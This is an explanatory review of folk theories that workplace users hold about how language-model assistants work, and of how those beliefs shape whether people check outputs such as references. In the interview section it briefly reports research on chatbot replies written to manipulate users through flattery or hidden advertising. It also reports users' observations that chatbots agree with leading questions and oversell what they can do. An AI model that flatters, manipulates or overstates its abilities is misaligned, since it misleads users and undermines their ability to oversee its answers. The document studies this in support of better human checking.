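# Folk theories of language models among workplace users and their effect on oversight

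## What folk theories are, and how a language model produces its answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people who use these assistants at work have no technical training. They still have ideas about where the answers come from, such as that the model looked something up or that it remembers what they typed last week. Researchers call these ideas folk theories, which are informal and often untested explanations that people use to predict how a system will behave. Folk theories matter because someone has to decide whether and how to check each answer.

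An office worker with a meeting in twenty minutes asks an assistant for a report on staff turnover and receives four pages with five references. If the worker believes that the model found the references in some kind of catalogue, they look like the safest part of the document, and the worker spends the twenty minutes on the wording of the summary. A colleague who believes that the model composes references the same way it composes sentences would start by searching for the five titles. Which choice is better depends on whether the assistant searched the web before answering, which neither of them may know. Not all assistants search the web, and one that can may search for one question and not for the next.

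### Mental models and folk theories

Researchers studied such beliefs before language models existed. Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) describes the internal pictures that people form of the devices they use, and distinguishes them from the accurate and complete accounts that engineers and teachers devise. A mental model in this sense is what a person has in mind when deciding which button to press. It is usually full of gaps, and people forget parts of it, mix up similar devices, and find it hard to work through in their heads. It need not be technically accurate, but it must work well enough for the person to use the device.

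Norman watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on several kinds of calculator. Only the simplest kind needed clearing before a new problem, yet the users cleared every machine, often pressing the button several times, and some admitted that the habit was superstition. Norman considered this a sensible simplification because one rule covers all calculators and an unnecessary clear takes only a keystroke. Similar caution with a language model takes more time. Looking up a reference and reading enough to see whether it supports a claim can take ten minutes, so a person who is unsure of the model can't check everything.

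*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) provides the classic case of a wrong theory that works. Kempton calls a theory "folk" when a social group shares it and its members acquired it from everyday experience or from one another. It counts as a "theory" because it applies to many situations, allows predictions and guides behaviour. The study drew on interviews with Michigan residents, 12 of whom talked about their thermostats in some detail, and on hourly recordings of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses.

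Some people held what Kempton calls the feedback theory, that the thermostat senses the temperature of the room and switches the furnace on and off. Heating engineers find this simplified but essentially right. Others held a valve theory, mistakenly believing that turning the dial up makes the furnace produce heat faster, as pressing a gas pedal makes a car go faster. Kempton estimated from the interviews and two small studies by other researchers that a quarter to a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

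The valve theory nevertheless led its holders to the useful conclusion that a lower setting burns less fuel. That is true, though the actual reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. One informant's husband reasoned from the more accurate feedback theory that turning the heating down at night saves nothing, because the furnace must later reheat everything in the house. He was wrong, and the mistake could have been expensive. The feedback theory gives the right answer only when combined with an account of heat loss. But the valve theory also encouraged people to fiddle constantly with the dial, and anyone who turned the heating up high and forgot about it wasted energy.

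It was also hard to dislodge. One informant, Bill, worked out a partial feedback theory under questioning, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

Kempton acknowledges that the people interviewed did not live in the houses with the recorders, so the link between a given theory and a given pattern of adjustments is an inference. A later British study, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, followed radiator settings in 47 flats for 12 months and found that about a quarter of households hardly touched the controls, so their beliefs about heating had very little effect on how they used them.

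In the 2010s researchers applied the idea to social media feeds, where software selects which posts each person sees. *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2014) reported that 62.5 per cent of 40 Facebook users did not know the software existed. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, also with 40 Facebook users, collected ten folk theories of how the feed worked and found that users made plans that depended on these theories. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, gathered people's metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from a much larger sample, with 3,375 people in the first of three studies.

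For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 from a university community. They concluded that folk theories draw on several sources of information and vary considerably in how easily they change. They treat mental models as closely related to folk theories, but a mental model is something like a functional blueprint, while a folk theory is a looser set of guiding beliefs about a whole system. The two overlap so much in work on language models that the choice of term matters little.

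Feeds, unlike thermostats, can change after people have learned how they work. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, points out that a company can change the mechanism without telling anyone, after which a theory that used to work may mislead people. Someone who learned that an assistant invents references may still believe it after the company has added web search. Someone who learned on a version with search may assume that a version without it doesn't invent references either.

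### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a mathematical paper, uses the standard definition of a model as a function that takes a string of text and a candidate token and returns the probability that the token comes next. For example, after "The meeting starts at nine o'", the token "clock" should get nearly all the probability.

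In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, so that the tokens which really do come next in an enormous collection of text receive high probabilities. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if one in a hundred, about 4.6. The score concerns one token at a time, but its effects reach further, because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of everything before it:

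p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To score well on the last line of a long calculation, a model has to make use of the lines above.

To produce a reply, the software uses the model's probabilities to choose a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sometimes choosing less likely tokens makes the prose less predictable and more varied. This process can produce false references. References have a regular form (surname, year, title, journal), so the model can write one in which each part is plausible given the rest, but no step checks the reference against a list of real works. The model may have learned enough about a famous book to get every detail right. For an obscure article, it may produce a hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or invented, and the false reference will look like a correct one.

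A pretrained model needs further training to become an assistant. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* calls this stage post-training, and also lists continued evaluation and improvement after release. Much of post-training uses human feedback, which OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* describes as demonstrations and preference comparisons. People write good replies or pick the better of two, and developers adjust the model's weights accordingly. Developers also use automatic feedback when a program can score the reply, for instance by testing whether code runs. This training changes how the model tends to answer, but it does not check the individual answers that workers receive.

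The developers can't simply read off how the model reached that answer either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that models learn their own strategies during training, and that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. It also reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, planned many words ahead when writing poetry and then wrote towards what it had planned, although it still produced its output one token at a time. This is a reason to use the word "predict" carefully.

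Most products now surround the model with other software. In retrieval, that software fetches documents from the web or a company database and gives them to the model with the question, so that the reply can draw on them. Tools work in a similar way. The model writes a request, such as a sum for a calculator or a query to a calendar, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model continues. An agent is a model that does this repeatedly. Asked to reschedule a meeting, it might read the calendar, choose a time, write to six people and update the room booking, using the result of each step in the next. The model still predicts tokens at every step, but other software now acts on its output, for example by sending emails.

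A user sees only part of this process, namely the question, the reply, and often a list of links or a notice that the model searched. Some products also show all or part of a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. The user does not see the weights or the training data, and usually does not see the company's standing instructions, the rule for drawing tokens, or the pages that a search returned but the reply did not use. A reference from a fetched page can look identical to one generated from the weights alone once someone has pasted both into a report.

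Hoefer, in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, gives several reasons why people struggle to form accurate mental models of AI products. The same request can produce different results, conversing in ordinary language encourages people to think of the system as a person, and companies replace the underlying model without changing the interface. Repeated use therefore teaches people much less about an AI assistant than about a calculator, which gives the same answer every time.

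### Lin's minimal model and six misconceptions

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives the most systematic account of where simplified pictures of these models go wrong. The article is conceptual and presents no new data on how common each misconception is. Its minimal model of a language-model product uses four distinctions: between pretraining and the finished product; between the range of answers a model could give and the one that appears; between information in the weights, in the text of the current conversation, and in separate storage that the product keeps; and between being able to do a task and being an agent with beliefs and wishes. Each misconception is partly true but blurs at least one of these distinctions.

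The most familiar folk theory is that models are "just autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots". Lin accepts that next-token prediction accurately describes the mechanism, but objects to treating it as a full account of what the product can do. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, a system that connects an older OpenAI model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The tools made most of the difference, so someone judging only the model would have underestimated the system.

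A related belief is that a model returns "the average of the internet". In fact, it learns a whole distribution of possible continuations, including rare ones. Lin attributes the blandness of much output to product choices, such as cautious instructions and a preference for likely tokens. The date when training stopped also doesn't determine what a product can get right. On a test of current facts, retrieval improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent relative to the same model without it. The "average" picture can mislead someone checking a report into thinking that an ordinary-sounding claim must reflect a consensus, or that an unusual one must be a mistake.

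Another folk theory is that models memorise their training data and copy it out. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous ones and boilerplate, which raises privacy and copyright concerns. But most output recombines patterns from many sources. Of these misconceptions, this one is the most directly relevant to the five references, because a person who thinks of the model as a store of copied text will assume that every reference it gives corresponds to a real source.

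Some workers believe that the assistant learns from every chat and remembers them, while others believe that it remembers nothing. Lin answers both beliefs by asking where a given product keeps information. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights. The model can use the current conversation as long as it fits within the amount of text the model can take in at once. The product may also keep notes, files or logs and feed parts of them back to the model later. A worker who corrects an error in one chat therefore can't assume that the assistant will avoid it in the next.

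Post-training alters the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, but the fifth misconception treats it as a removable safety filter over a neutral core. Lin's example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose censorship lies partly in the weights and partly in filters that the official app applies from outside. Independent groups have changed the part in the weights through further training and editing, so it is not permanent, even though it is not a separate layer either. This matters somewhat for checking, because a user can't strip away the politeness with a blunt prompt and reach a more truthful model underneath, since no such model exists.

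The last two beliefs are that models think like humans and that they understand nothing at all. Lin sets both aside and asks instead which tasks a system performs reliably. To users who hold the first belief, it seems natural to ask the model why it gave an answer and to accept the reply as they would a colleague's, although the explanation may not describe what caused the output. Users who hold the second belief have no reason to ask the model for anything difficult.

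### When a simplification misleads

Lin applies the scheme to publishers' rules on AI, which shows how Lin's standard differs from Kempton's. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin classes this as an instance of the autocomplete misconception because it leaves out retrieval and verification. The warning is an incomplete account of what current products can do, but it seems to me hard to fault as advice to an author submitting a list of references, since it prompts the author to check them.

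Kempton's standard is better for deciding what to check. A belief is harmful if it leads people to make wrong decisions about checking, whether or not an engineer would accept it.

By that standard, the value of the belief that "it only predicts words" depends on the product. Where the assistant has no retrieval, the belief helps the office worker by directing attention to the references. Where the assistant has searched the web, the five sources are much more likely to exist, and the belief directs attention to the wrong test. The worker may confirm that the titles are real without checking whether the sources support what the report attributes to them, or may discard five sound sources unread. The belief is most misleading with an agent, because "only words" suggests that nothing happens until a person acts on them. Like the feedback theory of the thermostat, it is accurate but too incomplete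 to guide action well on its own.

Beliefs that underrate models get less attention than beliefs that overrate them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) calls the two tendencies underclaiming and overclaiming, and gives the parrot metaphor as an example of underclaiming. It also notes that failures on deliberately tricky examples can overshadow acceptable results in ordinary use. Low expectations also carry over from older products. When Hoefer tested a voice-controlled calendar with 18 people, some spoke to it in clipped commands because of their experience with Siri or Zoom's transcripts, although it could generally handle a long, rambling account of a day. The computer science students in this small convenience sample were the most cautious, so technical training does not necessarily give people a better estimate of what a system can do.

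Knowing what an AI system can do seems to help people use it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites an earlier study in which players who judged an AI agent's abilities more accurately won more often. A person may have this knowledge without knowing how engineers built the system.

### Oversight and its failures

Oversight is what a user does to notice, check, correct or reject a model's output before it has consequences. The office worker first has to notice that a reference could be wrong, then verify it against a source other than the model, such as a library catalogue or the article itself. Asking the assistant whether its references are real does not count as verification. If the reference is wrong, the worker has to correct it or drop the claim that depends on it. A folk theory can keep the worker from suspecting the references at all,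 or lead the worker to mistake the assistant's reassurance for a check.

People using agents have to make part of the decision to rely on them before there is any output to inspect. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, distinguish delegation, letting a system act without first seeing what it will do, from adoption, taking up a suggestion after seeing it. They studied both in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates unmuted throughout, but 73 per cent of the muting decisions came later than was ideal, so the AI might already have lost the team points.

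Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the pair to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse of automation. They also count unwise delegation as overreliance, and they distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling. A worker who distrusts the assistant may still paste in its references without checking them because a meeting is about to start. Beliefs are therefore only one possible cause of a missed check, and a study that measures only trust does not measure oversight.

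Experiments often ask people for an answer of their own before showing them the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes for the cases in which one of the two is right and the other wrong:

| Person's first answer | Model's advice | What the person does | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Overreliance |
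| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance, a form of underreliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. The scheme is precise, but it fits office workers badly. A worker who receives five unfamiliar references has no first answer to keep, and can only tell the good ones from the bad by looking them up. How often people switch answers is therefore weak evidence of whether they would verify a reference.

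Underreliance is easy to overlook because rejecting a correct answer does no visible damage, but it can be the more common error. Gor and colleagues found that their trivia teams missed 3.9 per cent of the opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, while the rate of overreliance was 1.7 per cent. The players were skilled and had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, conditions that few offices reproduce. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, participants who judged a question too hard for the chatbot were less likely to agree with its answer. This helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to dismiss right ones, and on balance it lowered their accuracy.

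Doctors may be missing similar gains. Lin cites a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than colleagues with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group. We can't tell from the scores what the physicians believed about the model, and physicians did better in a later trial that used a redesigned way of working.

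The two errors need not be equally serious. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of chatbots for community health workers, argues that overreliance is worse, because a health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. This argument depends on how sound the fallback is. *The Decision to Verify* notes that some participants put web search ahead of the chatbot for every question, although people tend to favour search results that confirm what they already believe. An office worker who rejects five good references loses an afternoon and perhaps produces a worse report. The harm from accepting an invented reference depends on who reads the report next and whether that person checks it.

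## What users say in interviews about how a language model works

Most of what researchers know about the content of these theories comes from asking people to explain them. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople talked about chatbots such as ChatGPT. The participants had theories about how a chatbot works and where its knowledge comes from, what it is like, and what a user can expect of it. These theories also shaped the strategies people developed for dealing with chatbots.

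Sorting users' theories by which checks they make seem unnecessary is more useful for oversight. The theories people describe in interviews then fall into four loose groups: the model is a search engine or database, a person who thinks and reads, a machine that follows rules, or a learner that remembers the user. Many people hold more than one theory.

### A search engine or a database

In July and August 2023, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), most of whom used a chatbot at least weekly. Eighteen used ChatGPT and one used Microsoft's Bing Chat. Each participant drew a diagram of what happened to a message after they sent it, and explained it. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher", which picks out the keywords in a question, looks for them on the internet or in a database, and combines the results into an answer.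 Only one of these eight had a technical background. Six gave a roughly correct account, in which a single trained model generates the reply word by word, and all six had technical backgrounds.

Four more participants treated the process as a kind of magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Two of them also had technical backgrounds, so training in a technical field did not guarantee a better explanation. Users cannot tell from this view which parts of an answer are most likely to be wrong.

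People in other interviews also described language models as search tools. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) reports that several interviewees, including a clinical researcher, called ChatGPT a tool for mining or scraping internet data. They gave similar accounts despite rating their own knowledge very differently. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 27 adults in the United States and 26 in India who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. In hour-long interviews, they answered questions about their news habits, then shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, one Indian interviewee described chatbots as "nothing but a library".

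The theory is right about some products. Much of the text that developers use in pretraining comes from the web, and an assistant with retrieval really does search. Zhang's one Bing Chat user was among the eight who described a super searcher, and Bing Chat did search the web. His account was therefore closer to the truth than the same account from someone using the free version of ChatGPT, which at that time did not. (He also supposed that human beings helped to produce the answers.)

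Without retrieval, the theory is wrong because the model has no stored article to find. The theory also gives the office worker no reason to search for the five titles in the staff turnover report. At least one lawyer has told a court that he thought ChatGPT was a search engine, and the section on court records describes what followed.

When a model retrieves sources, the theory also leads people to skip checking whether those sources support the answer. Most of CNTI's interviewees took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate. They typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links to see which sites appeared, and judged the answer by the reputation of those sites. Few clicked through every time. One American saw no need to double-check because a user always can. But a link to a respectable newspaper does not show that the newspaper supports the sentence beside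 it, because the model writes that sentence itself.

When these interviewees did check an answer, the most common method was to put the same question to a second chatbot. This makes sense if the two chatbots are separate libraries, but their agreement is weaker evidence if the developers trained both models on much of the same text, because the models may then share a mistake.

One version of the theory can help users decide what to check. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people from their own contacts, mostly designers and computer scientists, and had them look things up with prototypes that combined GPT-4 with web search. Some participants thought that chatbots do best on subjects that many people have written about and broadly agree on, and distrusted them on local, specialised or recent matters.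 Lin would call this a form of the "average of the internet" misconception, but it is a much better guide to what to check than the assumption that every subject is equally well covered.

### A person who thinks and reads

CNTI's interviewees in both countries had few words for what a chatbot does with information, so they talked about it "thinking", "knowing" and "reading". Sometimes this was only shorthand, but often they also inferred that a chatbot that has read and understood its sources will report them accurately, so nobody needs to check the answer against them. This is a fair assumption about colleagues, because a person who cites a report in a meeting has usually looked at it.

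This picture is also partly true, since a model can often summarize a retrieved page well. CNTI corrects its interviewees by saying that chatbots don't reason, which seems too blunt and does little to help users decide what to check. The practical problem is that an answer can misreport a page the model received, or include a link that wasn't used to produce the answer. Some of Degachi's participants had encountered chatbots that generated fake links and others that found sources only after writing the answer.

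How much people check also depends on what kind of person they compare the chatbot to. Six of the 16 participants compared chatbots to entry-level assistants, experts, coworkers or salesmen. The participant who compared them to an entry-level assistant used ChatGPT and Copilot mostly for work, and said that they saved a lot of time at the start of a project but that "I have to double-check everything". A worker who thought of the same software as an expert would presumably check less.

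Participants who compared chatbots to people also said that chatbots want to please and therefore oversell their abilities. This motive is doubtful, but believing in it leads to sensible behaviour, as the valve theory of the thermostat did. Developers train assistants partly on which replies people prefer, and three of Degachi's participants had worked out that a leading question tends to get agreement whether or not the facts support it.

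Thinking of a model as a person is least helpful when it makes conversation seem like a way to check answers. Some participants in the same study tested answers by questioning the chatbot further. Follow-up questions can expose a colleague who is bluffing, because the colleague knows which parts are guesses and may reveal them, but a model's answer to "are you sure?" is more output that needs checking. Some of CNTI's interviewees told the chatbot in advance to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references, as one might brief a junior researcher, and still assumed that the answer would match whatever it cited. Interviewees who did not tolerate errors in the news would gently correct a chatbot and carry on.

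### A machine that follows rules

Other people think the model applies fixed rules that leave no room for judgement or bias. One of Zhang's participants pictured rules that matched keywords to databases. An American in the CNTI study said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and concluded that they could not give biased information. Many of the Indian interviewees used chatbots to avoid bias in the news media. One chose Perplexity, an AI search product, because they believed an answer drawn from several sources would be neutral.

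Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, found the same belief in a study of manipulative chatbot designs. They showed eleven pairs of chatbot replies to 34 people aged 18 to 29, most of them students. One reply in each pair was written to manipulate the reader through flattery, hidden advertising or similar means. One participant, who rated her understanding of AI at two out of five, described a potentially biased suggestion as "objective fact" that left no room for deception.

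Most products surround the model with fixed rules, including filters and software that decides which tool should handle a request, and five of Degachi's participants mentioned such components. But these rules don't determine the content of an answer. The training text and the preferences of the people who rated replies can both slant it, and Indian users who turned to a chatbot to escape the press were using models trained partly on press articles. This theory makes it seem unnecessary to look for what an answer leaves out, for instance by reading a source with a different point of view. Of CNTI's 53 interviewees, only one asked how much weight the chatbot had given to each of its sources.

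People who see a language model as a machine may blame its mistakes on the technology or on the user. In *Error Imaginations*, Knor (2025) showed two focus groups, with 24 German university students in all, mock chatbot answers to political questions. Some answers contained factual errors and others were refusals. The students attributed errors to the natural limits of the technology or to mistakes by the user, and Knor notes that companies present errors in the same way. Someone who blames their own question will probably rewrite it and try again, and may then accept the new answer without checking it.

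One of Degachi's participants had a more unusual theory. She had noticed large differences between answers when using a chatbot at night, and suspected that quality depended on how many other people were on the website. If she were right, answers given at quiet hours would need little checking.

### A learner that remembers the user

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants what they thought happened to their messages. Eight thought the company used them to judge whether an answer had been satisfactory, so that the system could give more answers like the successful ones. Ten thought the messages became training data. Eight of these ten pictured a single model shared by everyone, but two believed the model adapted to them alone. One of the two had noticed that ChatGPT's answers got much better during a conversation. The other hesitated to share her account because she thought another person's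 messages might spoil the training.

Both women were partly right. Later answers in a conversation often fit the user better, and a product that keeps notes between conversations works more as they imagined than ChatGPT did in 2023. Companies may also train later models on users' chats. But Lin warns against this belief about memory, and a user who thinks the assistant has learned from being corrected will see no need to check for the same error again.

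Users' beliefs about how a model learns from their messages also affect what they are willing to paste in. Participants who thought of their messages as a kind of rating found it hard to imagine that the text could reappear in someone else's answer. One could not see how the zip code in her prompt could help generate later responses. But a man who thought of his messages as training data gave ChatGPT his unpublished paper only one or a few sentences at a time.

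A third participant used ChatGPT for data analysis at work. She held the rating theory and was not worried about leaks, but because company policy forbade sharing datasets with the chatbot, she described the structure of the data instead. The policy made her more cautious than her theory would have. This is one person's account, but it casts doubt on the idea that correcting workers' beliefs is always the quickest way to change what they do.

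Where the information goes becomes more complicated when a chatbot can call on other services. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 adults in the United States whose occupations included healthcare, construction, sales and IT. The participants went through the steps of booking a hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, which at that time used an extension from the travel company Expedia, and then drew the path that their details had taken. For Gemini they produced four different pictures:

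- Four people saw the chatbot as the key player, which collected their details, consulted Google and completed the booking.
- Another four saw it as a window through which they dealt with Google.
- Four made no distinction between the chatbot and Google.
- Nine saw it as an agent that dealt directly with the hotel service, and left the parent company out.

For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew the agent but left out its developer, OpenAI. They also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more. Many applied their existing feelings about Google to Gemini. A university employee was comfortable giving a Google product her credit card number because Google is a big company, while a student refused because of Google's privacy record.

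These were mainly judgements about privacy, but the drawings matter for oversight too. Everyone pictured ChatGPT passing the details to a service that would complete the booking. ChatGPT could not book a hotel at the time, even with the Expedia extension, although it would ask for a name and credit card details when told to make a booking. Someone relying on that picture would have had no reason to ask the hotel whether the reservation existed. The study doesn't show whether any participants would have asked, because the researchers stopped them before the last step and showed them a screenshot of a successful booking.

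### How people build their theories

Li and colleagues found that people form theories in three ways: by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by drawing conclusions from their own exchanges with chatbots, and by making analogies with familiar objects. The other studies give examples of each.

Engineers use "machine learning" mostly to mean training that takes place before release, but anyone else may well think it means that the machine learns as they use it. People also pick up phrases without understanding them well. One of Degachi's participants gave the correct account of next-word prediction but prefaced it with "I've heard". When people have no technical term, they use a human one, as CNTI's interviewees did with "reading", and with it they adopt the assumption that the chatbot has understood the page.

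Users draw conclusions from their own experience, sometimes from a single event. One of Zhang's participants typed a classmate's name into Copilot, a programming assistant, and watched it fill in the classmate's school ID number. From then on, he was wary of what models memorise. A student in Shi's study saw at once that a list of references might be false because ChatGPT had often given her links whose content did not match. But experience with one product can mislead people about another. Some of Degachi's participants had met fake links elsewhere, so they were unsure what the links in the prototypes were for, and most did not realise that the links showed the system had searched the web.

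People learn less from a chatbot's mistakes than one might expect. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees said that a chatbot had given them inaccurate information at least once, but few could describe a specific instance, and the experience had not discouraged them from using chatbots. They mostly checked answers that contradicted what they already thought or that had serious consequences. If that is typical, people remember the errors that looked wrong and count the plausible ones as correct answers. Users who base their theory of the model on experience will therefore tend to overestimate its reliability.

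People don't always need experience with a chatbot to form theories about how it behaves. Most of Knor's students had never used one for political information, but they had vivid ideas about why it would go wrong and how it might manipulate people, and they avoided using it for political information. As Knor points out, people who stay away never find out whether they were right. This was a pilot study with a preliminary analysis of field notes, so it is stronger evidence that some people reason this way than that many do.

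Analogies depend on what a person already knows. One of Degachi's participants explained chatbots to others as an extreme version of the typing suggestions on a phone, with more context. Some participants thought a chatbot was a more powerful search engine, and others thought the two had nothing in common. People also think of these systems as minds when there is no conversation to prompt the comparison. Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, interviewed 20 people about Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture. They too credited the model with mental states, and they reasoned both from particular pictures to a general rule and from a general idea to an explanation of the picture in front of them.

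### Holding several theories at once

People pick up their theories piecemeal, so their explanations may be inconsistent. The participant in Degachi's study who had heard about next-word prediction then said that the system takes a question, finds corresponding resources in "this database" and tries to assemble a response. Several others also switched between the two accounts. They described a statistical model when asked how chatbots work in general, but mentioned databases especially often when discussing a particular search. Eleven of the 16 participants were unclear about how the data, the model and their question combined to produce an answer.

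Shi and colleagues found a similar mixture of beliefs about intention. Some participants thought that a flattering or authoritative reply was meant to persuade them. Others insisted that the model was only predicting text. A third group accepted that it had no inner states but still described its replies in terms of care, desire or disappointment. A computer science student, looking at a list of invented references, used the technical term for the error but also gave the model a motive, saying that it was "hallucinating... making things up to look authoritative".

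Shi and colleagues suggest that both beliefs carry risks. People who see a social partner may trust it as they would a person, while people who see only statistics may overlook manipulative wording. This is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. Participants' ratings of their own understanding of AI had no clear relation to how often they noticed manipulation. The paper also gives inconsistent overall counts of noticing. One is 310 of 374 comparisons, and the other is an average of about 7.5 scenarios out of 11, which would make about 255, so the participants' own words are more dependable evidence than the counts.

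Whether people check an answer depends on the theory they use when it arrives, which may differ from the one they give in an interview. Kempton's informant Bill could work out how a thermostat functions when someone questioned him, but he later went back to his old habits. A worker may likewise be able to explain next-word prediction and still treat the references in an answer as search results. In *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026) found a related gap among undergraduates on a technology ethics course. In 64 diagrams of how they understood generative AI and its use, the students mostly showed that they knew the names of tools and what people do with them. They showed little knowledge of how the systems work or of when and why to use them. People need to know when and why to use a system to make decisions about checking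 its answers.

### What this evidence can establish

Interviews and focus groups are good at revealing what people believe and how they came to believe it. No one would have thought to include the theory about night-time traffic in a questionnaire. But the numbers in these studies don't show how common a belief is. Finding eight super searchers among 19 people isn't enough to estimate their share of chatbot users in general, let alone of workers. CNTI's *About This Study* explains that the method shows the breadth of people's experiences but not their frequency, and that a theme generally qualified for the report if three interviewees in one country shared it. Polls are better suited to measuring prevalence, and the next section covers several, including the survey of 2,301 American adults that *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses.

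The evidence on behaviour is also limited. Zhang and colleagues relied partly on what people remembered doing, and warn that participants may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. CNTI watched people work on a question, as did Degachi and colleagues, so both have better evidence of whether anyone opened a link. But observers can't tell whether someone skips the links because they trust the chatbot or because they are in a hurry. To show that people's theories affect how much they check, researchers would have to change the theories and see whether the checking changed too.

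Interview questions may also create the theories they are meant to record. One of Zhang's participants used ChatGPT daily, but when the interviewer asked her to draw how it worked, she said, "I never thought about that before." She still produced a drawing, which the researchers classified as magic. The interview script in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), another study with ChatGPT, asks whether ChatGPT's responses describe how it arrived at its answer. A participant who had never considered this may well form an opinion on the spot. When Shi's participants noticed nothing manipulative in either reply, the moderator told them what kind of manipulation the scenario was meant to contain before continuing, so some of their later comments were reactions to the moderator's definition.

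*Making sense of AI* (Jimenez, Kim and Fitzgerald, 2026), a study of diaries and group discussions, argues that laypeople work out what kind of thing AI is as they talk about it, using whatever everyday categories suit the occasion. If so, the same person might describe AI one way in an interview and another way at a desk with a deadline. Researchers have not settled how best to elicit these beliefs. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), from September 2026, proposes a workshop on the methods and challenges of doing so.

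Only some participants talked about their jobs. Zhang's interviews contain the most about work, including company data, advertising copy and emails. The clinical researcher in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* used an institution's customised version of ChatGPT, and one of Degachi's participants drew on work experience to describe the entry-level assistant. Wang's participants had a wide range of occupations, but the researchers asked them about booking a hotel. CNTI focused on news and everyday information, and the studies by Shi, Knor and Ganguly drew mainly or entirely on students. Degachi and colleagues set search tasks about recipes, art movements, email services and mushrooms, and participants did not have to answer to a manager or client if they accepted a wrong answer.

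## Surveys of what people believe and whether they check

A national poll suggests that a great many Americans, like some of the people interviewed, think a chatbot looks up its answers. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults and weighted the answers to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. About 30 per cent of respondents used AI chatbots at least sometimes, and 42 per cent had never used one.

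The often-quoted figure that only 28 per cent of people know how ChatGPT works comes from this poll. The two organisations concentrated on attitudes in their own report but published their full data, and *How do people think AI works?* analyses the answers about how the technology works. One question concerned what AI is actually doing when it responds to a prompt, and respondents chose between four descriptions:

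- looking up the exact answer in a database (45 per cent)
- guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned (28 per cent)
- following a script of prewritten responses (21 per cent)
- passing on an answer that a person in the background writes (6 per cent)

According to the analysis, the question was about AI in general, not ChatGPT. Some of the 28 per cent who chose the right answer may have been guessing, since a random pick from four options would be right 25 per cent of the time. But people with no idea at all would have chosen each option about equally often, and these respondents clearly preferred the database.

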